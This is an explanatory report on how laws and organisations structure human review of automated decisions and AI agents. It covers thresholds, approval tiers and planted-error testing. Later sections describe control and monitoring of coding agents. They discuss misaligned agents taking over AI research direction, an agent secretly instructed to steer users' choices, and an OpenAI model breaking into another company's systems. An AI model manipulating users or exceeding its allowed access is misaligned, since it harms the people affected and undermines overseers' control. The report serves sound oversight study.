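The ICO found that employers often misjudged whether their decisions were solely automated. Most of those it engaged with thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that many managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applications. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications first and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although a person clicks the button, the ICO treats these rejections as solely automated.

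The test therefore applies to each person separately, and one pipeline can produce both kinds of decision. To know which candidates are owed safeguards, the employer needs records of what managers opened and for how long, because a policy that requires review of every application does not establish that each review took place.

California's test is more detailed. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) has written regulations that cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) quotes the three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any requirement is missing,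 a business that uses the technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs or health care, must notify people beforehand, explain its use of the technology on request and offer an opt-out. These duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision. Critics told the agency that the narrower wording would let companies avoid the rule with a bare minimum of human involvement, and asked it to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains its replies to comments, says that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it, and that a business can't exempt itself simply by certifying that a human is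 involved. These replies should help anyone who argues that a ten-second review is too short to count. But the requirement for time is in the agency's explanation, not in the rule, and neither specifies a minimum.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review a claim before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The same applies when an insurer directly refuses to authorise treatment in advance. The law took effect after 30 June 2026.

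The enacted text of this law does not mention AI, so some descriptions of it as a ban on AI denials are out of date. A summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, for example, describes an earlier version that prohibited using AI to deny claims on medical grounds. The enacted version is broader in one respect, because a director can't simply follow a recommendation, whether it comes from AI, a nurse or a contractor. It covers only denials, so insurers can still automate approvals. If doctors in Arizona now denied claims at the pace journalists reported at Cigna, it is hard to see how they could be reviewing each one individually.

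| Rules | What the person must do | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Have a real part in the decision, according to regulators | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK, Article 22A | Have meaningful involvement | Most decisions are lawful, with safeguards |
| California | Understand the output, analyse it and have authority to change the decision | The business owes notice, access and an opt-out |
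| Arizona | Review each medical denial with independent judgement | The insurer may not deny the claim |

None of these tests measures whether the reviewer catches errors. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues would probably pass all four, although seeing the AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The tests can exclude a reviewer who does nothing, but to know whether its reviewers are effective, an organisation has to measure their detection rate.

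### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, rather than starting from a decision about a person as the GDPR does. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness or help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. Some systems are excluded from this category because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but a system that profiles people cannot be excluded. A company like SCHUFA would therefore gain little from arguing that its score only helped prepare the bank's decision.

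The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

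A benefits office that gives reviewers two minutes for files that take four could be failing in its duty to support them, even if the software is excellent. The Act sets no minimum time, however, so regulators or courts will have to decide how far the duty extends to staffing.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, duties for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment, migration and essential services, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

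Systems already on the market before these dates are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

### Would a new threshold be a "substantial modification"?

Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change made after a system goes on the market that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A high-risk system changed in this way needs a new assessment. Whoever makes the change can also become legally responsible as the provider, as datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains.

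The definition does not mention thresholds, so the answer depends on what the provider planned and what the change does. Consider four changes at a benefits office that has bought a system to pick out claims for review:

- The office lowers the threshold from 0.10 to 0.09. If the provider tested the system at every setting from 0.05 to 0.20 and documented that range, the change was planned and is not a substantial modification.
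- The office lowers the threshold to 0.02, which the provider never tested. This could be a substantial modification if the system no longer meets the requirements for accuracy or oversight at that setting.
- The office starts to refuse every claim above 0.86 automatically. It is now using a system sold for choosing claims to review as a system for refusing them, which looks like a new purpose. The office could take on the provider's duties.
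- The office dismisses half its reviewers. This is not a modification at all, because the AI system is the same, although the office may no longer be giving its reviewers the support that the Act requires.

These answers are inferences from the definition, and official guidance could change them. The European Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to the artificialintelligenceact.eu page on *Article 96*. The guidelines were still in preparation when the Brussels think tank CERRE published its report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* in June 2026.

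The first and last examples are governance events that would need approval under the example limits suggested earlier, but the law might not treat either as a substantial modification. An office that required approval only for changes that met the legal definition would therefore miss changes that affect hundreds of claimants a day.

### US bank guidance

US bank regulators have moved away from detailed expectations. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued revised guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve published as letter SR 26-2. It replaced the 2011 letter, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

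The guidance says it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. A footnote adds that supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. U.S. Bank's penalties would fall under that footnote because they were for breaking anti-money-laundering law, not for departing from guidance on models.

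The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, the regulators say, they are new and changing quickly. The OCC's companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these kinds. In the meantime, banks have guidance on how to test a conventional model that scores loan applications, but not an AI agent that does the same task.

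The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes", which always give the same output for the same input. A referral threshold could fall under this exclusion. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and one line of code sends every payment above 0.10 to an investigator. Taken alone, that line is a deterministic rule, so a bank could argue that the guidance covers only the model.

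The text better supports the opposite view. It excludes rules only where no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins "their design or use". A bank that derived 0.10 from the cost of a review and the expected loss, as in the referral rule, used economic theory to design it. The guidance also treats "parameter values" bought from a vendor as raising the same concerns as complete models, and under it banks should judge a model's results against its business use. A model that is accurate in general may do badly at a threshold of 0.10, so testing it without the threshold would leave out much of that use.

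However, under this reading, the bank that had thought least about its threshold would have the best argument for ignoring the guidance. A bank that chose 0.10 because it had only 30 investigators could say that no theory was involved and that its threshold is therefore an excluded rule. U.S. Bank's old system of queries and caps might also fall entirely outside the guidance's scope.

The regulators partly close this gap by saying that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. A threshold therefore needs controls whether or not it is part of a model. But this instruction is no more enforceable than the rest of the guidance.

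The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. When a bank wrongly blocks an honest customer's payment, the customer may suffer a serious loss while the bank loses almost nothing. A bank could therefore manage its model risk well by this definition and still set W, the cost of a wrongful refusal, far too low. Consumer protection and discrimination laws may cover some of that harm, but a bank that reviews its threshold only for model risk could overlook it.

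### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses a more demanding method. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

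The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results a change must achieve. The third assesses the changes' benefits and risks. The changes should keep the device within its intended use.

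A device's operating threshold is the score at which it reports a finding. The law on these plans does not mention thresholds, so a manufacturer that wants to adjust one under a plan must include the change in the plan and explain how it will test the new threshold. Otherwise, the ordinary rule applies, and the change could easily need a new authorisation because moving a threshold affects how many ill patients the device misses and how many healthy ones it flags.

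Imagine software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves suspicious ones to the front of a radiologist's queue. Its plan lets the manufacturer change the threshold if the software still detects at least 92 per cent of bleeds and correctly leaves at least 85 per cent of healthy scans alone. The manufacturer lowers the threshold from 0.40 to 0.35, with these results for 1,000 scans, of which 50 show a bleed:

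| Threshold | Bleeds flagged | Healthy scans flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 46 (92%) | 95 (10%) | 141 |
| 0.35 | 47 (94%) | 133 (14%) | 180 |

The new threshold meets both conditions, so the change can go ahead. If a threshold of 0.30 wrongly flagged 18 per cent of healthy scans, it would fail the second condition and the plan would not permit it. The manufacturer and the regulator agreed on which errors were acceptable before either knew which threshold would be convenient. This is an advantage over SR 26-2, which lets the bank decide which errors are acceptable, and over a committee that meets after the engineers have chosen a threshold.

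But the plan sets conditions only on the software's errors. In the example, the radiologist receives 28 per cent more flagged scans, and the software finds one more bleed. If the extra work causes the radiologist to miss two bleeds they would otherwise have caught, patients are worse off, but the change still passes. The plan binds the manufacturer, which does not control how many radiologists a hospital employs. A plan for a benefits pipeline would need a condition on reviewers' time as well as on the model's errors.

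The AI Act has a similar rule. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. In both cases, the organisation can make changes faster because it committed to them in advance. Neither method helps much when the system must respond to something nobody foresaw, such as a new kind of fraud.

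### The moral crumple zone

When rules require a person in the pipeline, that person can end up being blamed if the system fails. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator in a highly automated system may take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

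One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying manually in such conditions. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the handoff that had put them in this position.

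The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, is a more mixed example. The Uber test car that hit the pedestrian was driving itself, and Uber had switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into it. US crash investigators concluded that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber's poor safety procedures contributed to the crash. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had some control, because they could have watched the road, but the company had made many of the choices that left a single distracted person as the last protection.

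Most of the rules above seem designed to prevent this outcome, because they place duties on an organisation. The GDPR and UK law place them on the organisation that controls the data, California's rules on the business, and the AI Act on providers and deployers, so a rejected applicant does not have to prove which employee was careless. The AI Act goes furthest, since it requires deployers to give overseers authority, training and support, some of which the people in Elish's cases lacked.

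The safeguards for automated decisions apply only when a decision is solely automated, so an organisation can avoid them by adding a reviewer whose involvement is meaningful. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision and can take it outside the rules, from human intervention, which a person can request after an automated decision.

Suppose a tool would wrongly reject 100 job applicants. If the employer adds a reviewer who meets the legal test but catches only 20 per cent of the mistakes, 80 people are wrongly rejected and have no right under these provisions to ask for the decision to be reconsidered. If the employer instead automates the rejections and provides the safeguards, and a quarter of the 100 successfully contest the result, 75 are wrongly rejected, five fewer than with the reviewer. If the reviewer caught half of the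 mistakes, only 50 would be wrongly rejected, so the applicants would do better with the reviewer. This is another reason to measure the share of mistakes a reviewer catches before relying on one for protection.

Arizona's law has a different weakness. It requires a medical director to review a claim, using their own judgement, before the insurer can deny it. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that the director no longer has to sign a refusal to authorise treatment, but the insurer must record which director was responsible. That record helps a regulator find out who made the decision. But if the insurer sends one doctor 500 denials a day, the record will name the doctor for each one and may not show who set the workload.

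Blame also does not always fall on the person with the least control. After U.S. Bank limited its alerts, regulators penalised the bank and a senior officer, not the investigators who never received the missing cases. Albright's explanation of how Kentucky's judges behaved even suggests that following a recommendation can protect a person from blame. Elish drew on a small number of accidents, which do not show how often the person with the least control is blamed. That outcome seems more likely after one dramatic failure with a visible operator than in a benefits office, where a refused claimant may never learn who read the file.

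An organisation can be fully responsible to outsiders and still blame a reviewer internally, by warning or dismissing them. Preventing that requires a record of who set the threshold and the workload and who chose what information the reviewer saw, as well as who clicked the button. Of the rules described here, the Federal Reserve's guidance comes closest to recommending such a record. It says that sound practice includes identifying the people responsible for key activities throughout a model's life, but banks do not have to follow it.

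## Handoffs when the automated step is an AI agent

An AI agent can take dozens of actions in a single task, and the result of each one affects what it does next. An agent that pays suppliers might open an email, read the attached invoice, find the supplier in the company's records, enter the amount in the accounts and send the payment. A person could step in before every action or only before the payment. How the rules on automated decisions apply depends on whether a person took a real part in the decision, which is harder to judge when the agent has already made dozens of smaller decisions.

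### Limits and permissions as thresholds

With agents, the threshold is often a spending limit, a permission or a class of action instead of a score. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three classes. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone. It also takes medium-risk actions without waiting for approval, but an operator is notified. It needs a person's approval for high-risk or irreversible actions.

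A company can also build limits into the way an agent pays. *Virtual cards for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Ramp, which sells such cards, describes caps on each payment and on the total, a limit on the number of payments in a given period, and a list of approved types of merchant. If a payment breaks any of these rules, the system declines it. A declined payment is referred to a person only if the company has arranged for that.

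A spending limit controls how much a single mistake can cost, but unlike a fraud score, it does not estimate whether a payment is wrong. Under a $1,000 limit, an agent can pay a fraudster $900 without review, while a $1,100 payment to a supplier of twenty years has to wait.

One approval may cover many payments. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, an agent made by the software company Coupa prepared 14 batches in its first five weeks of use, containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. A person or a separate system has to approve each release. The average batch held 171 payments totaling about $1.4 million, so a person who reviewed one in ten minutes would have about 3.5 seconds per payment.

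### An agent pays an invoice

Suppose a company lets its agent pay up to $1,000 alone, and a supplier emails an invoice for $4,200.

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read the email and the invoice | The agent |
| Match the invoice to a supplier and an order | The agent |
| Enter a draft in the accounts | The agent, which notifies the finance team |
| Change the supplier's bank details, if the invoice gives new ones | A person |
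| Pay the $4,200 | A person |

Some real products divide the work similarly. ITWeb's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* describes Microsoft's Payables Agent, which reads incoming email, matches invoices to suppliers and prepares transactions for a person to approve.

How useful the approver is depends on what the screen shows. AWS recommends showing the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the steps taken so far. But if the agent misread $420.00 as $4,200, all four could repeat the mistake, so the approver also needs the original invoice and some independent information. ApprovalMax, which sells approval software, offers an agent that compares each bill with the supplier's earlier ones and flags unusual changes in amount, frequency, currency or accounting code. Its finance chief says in The Paypers' *ApprovalMax launches AI layer for bill approvals* that approvers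 often lack the information they need to reject a bill, but rarely the authority. This is a vendor's view, though it fits the experiment in which radiologists benefited from a clinical history that the AI didn't have.

If the approver is away, AWS suggests passing the request to a second person after a set time or using a safe default. Leaving the invoice unpaid is the safe default for the company, but it may not be safe for a small supplier.

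Now suppose the company raises the limit from $1,000 to $10,000. It receives 1,000 invoices a month:

| Size of invoice | Invoices | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 700 | $210,000 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 250 | $750,000 |
| Over $10,000 | 50 | $1,500,000 |

The agent used to pay 9 per cent of the money without human approval, and now pays 39 per cent. People approve 50 invoices a month instead of 300. The change would easily count as material under the example limits suggested earlier for threshold changes.

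The referral rule can be used to work out how common bad invoices must be for the new limit to be right. A review is worthwhile when p > r/(dL), so if every invoice is equally likely to be bad, the amount at stake, L, must be more than r/(dp). Suppose a review costs $10, approvers catch 80 per cent of bad invoices, and the company loses the full amount of any they miss. The right limit is then $1,000 if one invoice in 80 is bad, and $10,000 if one in 800 is.

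If the true figure is one in 80, about three of the 250 newly exempt invoices will be bad each month, costing about $9,400. Reviewing all 250 would cost $2,500 and save $7,500. The higher limit might also attract more fraud, because anyone who learned of it could send a false invoice for $9,900.

The pressure to raise limits is understandable because people's time is often the largest running cost. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by a software executive, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost of running one banking customer-service agent.

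### Small actions that add up

A limit on each payment can miss a large expense that is split into smaller ones. If an agent can pay up to $1,000 without human approval, and a supplier bills a $9,000 job as ten invoices of $900, the agent can pay all ten without anyone approving the total. This can happen without any intent to deceive, such as when a contractor bills weekly.

A daily cap on the agent's total spending would help, but it is hard to set. A $3,000 cap would stop the fourth $900 payment, but it would also stop most of the agent's ordinary small invoices, which total about $10,000 per working day. A better rule would limit the agent to $1,000 per supplier per month, which would send the second $900 invoice to a person. It would also refer invoices from every regular supplier that bills more than $1,000 a month, and the company would have to decide whether that was worth the reviewers'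 time.

Different kinds of action can also combine to cause harm. Suppose the company had let the agent change suppliers' bank details without approval, because anyone can change them back. The agent copies a wrong account number from a forged invoice and then pays $900 into that account. Both actions were within its permissions, but once the payment is made, restoring the old bank details doesn't recover the money. Someone who sorts actions by risk one at a time would miss this, so they also have to consider what each action makes possible later.

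### What users approve, and what they stop being asked

Coding agents provide the best data on approvals because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has published two sets of figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. The first is from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) and the second is from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In the table, a turn is the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

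| Measure | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests approved | Requests to Claude Code users | 97% |
| Plans rejected | Plans that Claude presented for approval | 39% |
| Has a standing rule allowing certain shell commands | Active command-line users, June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Has bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | Claude Code users | 62% |
| Started with permission checks bypassed | Interactive sessions | 25% |
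| Approved every action automatically | Sessions of people who joined after 19 September 2025 | About 20% for new users, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Interrupted by the user | Turns in interactive sessions | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |

Anthropic reports that 5 per cent of standing permissions allow the agent to run any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow it to run a general programming tool such as Python, which gives it almost as much freedom. A user who clicks once to avoid an interruption may be approving thousands of later actions.

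Experienced users auto-approve more but also interrupt more. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

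The approval rate of 97 per cent has the same weakness as a low override rate, because a user who rejects requests at random can have the same rate as one who rejects the dangerous ones. The rate also leaves out actions that run under a standing permission. If 900 of 1,000 actions need no request and the user approves 97 of the other 100, 997 actions go ahead.

The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people read plans more carefully, perhaps because there are fewer of them. But users may reject a plan over a matter of taste, so the rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

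To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work and replaced the text of one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. "Auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers and auto mode both missed 110 commands.

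Anthropic was testing its own product, and people working in an artificial environment may be less careful than they would be with their own files. Even so, the gap is large, and the fall over a session is what one would expect if people tire of approving requests. The company's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode.

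On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans. The classifier decides whether to allow each action, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. For anyone who hadn't chosen a setting, Anthropic's update changed who approves the agent's actions. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests make people careless, but points out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

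The February study also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, nearly half of which were in software engineering. Anthropic could see only one action at a time, so the 0.8 per cent figure, like the limit on each payment, can miss a series of individually reversible actions whose combined result can't be undone.

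### Handing over research decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that in a typical coding session people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Agents may start to make both kinds of decisions in some settings, including AI companies' own research.

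Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, examine this possibility. They work at Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI systems. By "Handoff" they mean the gradual delegation of AI research and development to agents, which is a lasting redesign and not the transfer of a single case. It has three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. They divide decision-making into two functions:

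- Direction-setting is deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run.
- Authorisation is approving decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as starting a costly training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents.

The evidence is strongest for the first two parts. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and automated monitors do most of the reviewing. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one of Anthropic's monitors flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people see about 50 of them. Another checks actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Like an approval rate, that figure doesn't measure how many dangerous actions got through.

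The evidence on decision-making is thinner. Pistillo and colleagues say that people still set the broad direction and make the most consequential decisions. As an early sign of change, they cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic test that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real projects. Claude's choice held up 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Skill at choosing the next step could make companies more willing to let agents set the direction, but it isn't evidence that they have done so.

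Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that companies report how much of their AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work at the company in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "led" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. The estimate relies on internal records such as messages between staff. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries its own risk.

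The 26 per cent figure does not measure authorisation. A task that Claude led might have been to repair a data file, and a person may have approved the result. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* treats the figure in its summary as a sign that agents are increasingly taking over safety assessments and decisions to release models. The claim in its main text that people still control such decisions is better supported.

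### Why delegating decisions could raise the risk

Pistillo and colleagues start from the fact that no company can guarantee that its agents pursue the goals their developers intended. Tests are also getting worse at distinguishing misaligned agents, which have the wrong goals, from sound ones. If companies keep delegating more to agents, one may eventually give a misaligned agent control of its research unknowingly.

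The danger grows with each function the company hands over. A person can refuse to use bad work from an agent that only carries out experiments. An agent that sets the direction could use up the safety team's computing time on useless experiments, and one that can authorise decisions could release a model with too few safeguards. Bad judgement is also harder to spot than bad code, since it might take months to discover that an experiment wasn't worth running. Because agents help to build the next models, the wrong goals could also pass from one generation to the next. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

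The first premise is hard to dispute, since leaders at AI companies say the same. But the argument does not establish how likely the outcome is, which depends on how often agents have harmful goals and whether anyone would notice in time. It also doesn't follow that a human signature would prevent it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen that option anyway.

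Commercial pressure makes further delegation likely. Anthropic reports that about 80 per cent of the time in Claude sessions is spent waiting for a human. In a 100-minute session, doubling the agent's speed would save 10 minutes, while halving the wait would save 40. As agents get faster, human steps make up more of the remaining delay, and removing them becomes more tempting.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose how much computing power agents can use for experiments without approval. Such a limit has the same weakness as the limit on invoices, because a hundred small experiments could together set a direction that nobody approved. They also want companies to list the decisions they will never delegate. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not specified which.

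### Reviews of a whole model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a series of approvals that apply to a model instead of to its individual actions. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work), and external deployment (when outsiders can use it). A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

The first move matters because it expands what the model can reach. OpenAI's most advanced models have no live internet access during training. Once employees are using a model, they can give it access to the internet, internal messages, code and company systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy. One approval therefore allows many later actions.

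OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves unclear which decisions always go to them. The company also says it has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so the process can at least delay a release.

### Capability thresholds

Some of these company decisions depend on a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers safety requirements for a whole model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm reaches "High" and must have sufficient safeguards before release. A model that could create unprecedented routes to severe harm reaches "Critical" and must also have safeguards during development. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory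 Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and the board committee oversees their decision.

Capability thresholds work differently from the ones that route claims or payments:

| | Routing threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What someone assesses | One claim, payment or action | A whole model |
| How often | Up to thousands of times a day | A few times during development |
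| What crossing it triggers | A person examines that case | The company has to add safeguards or hold the model back |
| How to look for mistakes | Sample cases on the other side | Run more or better tests on the same model |

The referral rule is little use for a capability threshold because it needs many similar cases to estimate the chance of harm. Whether a model passes one kind of threshold is also weak evidence of whether it passes the other. A model far below "High" could still pay the wrong supplier, so it would need a spending limit.

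In August 2026, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming system, Astra, might have reached the critical capability threshold for cybersecurity, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A different OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and stopped many related research projects until they could meet a stricter security standard.

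OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework, which it had described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said it was making its safeguards tougher. But OpenAI sets the thresholds, tests its own models against them and can rewrite them when a model gets close to them, so outsiders would need to compare the old and new versions to know whether the standard had risen.

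## How to control a handoff and changes to it

Outsiders can judge whether a company has loosened a threshold only if they know the old value, the new value and the reason for the change. A benefits office needs the same information about its own thresholds. It also needs routine controls, because reviewers can become less careful, queues can grow and fraud can change while the settings stay the same.

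### Test errors, samples and the power to say no

Planting test errors is the most direct way to measure a detection rate. The office takes old claims with known answers, changes the identifying details and puts them in the queue. Reviewers know that some claims are tests but not which ones. The software must stop test claims from triggering payments. In the 10,000-case example, 20 harmful test claims a day would take up 2 per cent of review time. If reviewers caught 90 of the 100 planted in a working week, the true detection rate would probably lie between 83 and 94 per cent. Planting honest claims as well would show how often reviewers wrongly refuse them.

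The best evidence for planting errors as a control comes from Anthropic's experiment with coding agents. Testers caught only 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands, which an approval rate could not have revealed. The experiment shows that planted errors can measure vigilance, but it doesn't show that they improve it. They also measure only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, so an office that plants only forged payslips won't learn whether reviewers notice a false address.

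Random samples of real claims can reveal mistakes nobody anticipated. Samples from below the threshold show what the model misses. For sampled claims above the threshold, a second reviewer can decide each claim again without seeing the first decision, which finds wrongful refusals even if the claimant never appeals. In the example, 32 of the 356 refusals each day are wrong, so a random sample of 30 refusals would contain about three wrongful ones. Re-reviewing 30 refusals and 30 approvals a day, and examining 60 claims from below the threshold, would take 12 per cent of review time.

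U.S. Bank found a serious problem through sampling and responded by ending the sampling. A manager should therefore need someone else's approval to cancel sampling that tests the manager's own threshold.

Reviewers also need authority to override a single case and to stop the automated step when many cases look wrong. Hotline staff in Allegheny County could override single cases, which may have helped them act on calls that scored too low. Stopping the whole pipeline would delay the 9,490 honest claims among each day's 10,000. If one employer's wage data turned out to be wrong, the office could instead suspend automated decisions only for that employer's staff. The FSB's June draft describes a "kill switch" that can range from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation.

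### Owners, records and full queues

The main evidence for the other daily controls is what has happened without them. A named owner is meant to prevent what happened at ICE, where the office in charge of the risk assessment process closed and nobody took over. The owner needs power over both the threshold and the reviewers' workload. The role takes some of a senior person's time and may mean taking power from two existing managers. Having an owner also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since senior managers backed U.S. Bank's caps.

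A complete case record should contain:

- the score, the model version and the threshold in force at the time
- the route the case took and any time limit it reached
- what the reviewer could see, and how long the file was open
- the decision, the reason for it and the name of the person who made it
- any later appeal, correction or evidence about the true answer.

People need the first two items to work out why two similar claimants got different treatment, and the third to tell whether someone reviewed a case or just clicked through it. Keeping all three requires storage and protection of private data. It also creates a risk for staff, because a manager could use the times to push careful reviewers to go faster, as a doctor at Cigna said her managers did.

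A safe default determines what happens to referred claims that nobody can read in time. It addresses the backlog in which a bank releases suspicious payments unread. Which default is safe depends on whose losses count. In the example, 36 per cent of referred claims are harmful. If paying a harmful claim costs £200, paying an unread referred claim costs £72 on average. Refusing it costs an average of £128 if a wrongful refusal also costs £200, and £1,280 if a wrongful refusal costs £2,000.

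Holding every claim until someone reads it avoids both errors but makes honest people wait, perhaps for weeks if the queue keeps growing. A better default would be to pay the lowest-scoring claims in the queue and have reviewers read the rest. This has the same effect as raising the threshold, so the office should log it as a threshold change.

### Changing a threshold step by step

A material change to a threshold needs more than a signature. Each of these steps can stop a bad change, or at least limit the damage:

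1. State the reason, and the result that would show the change had worked.
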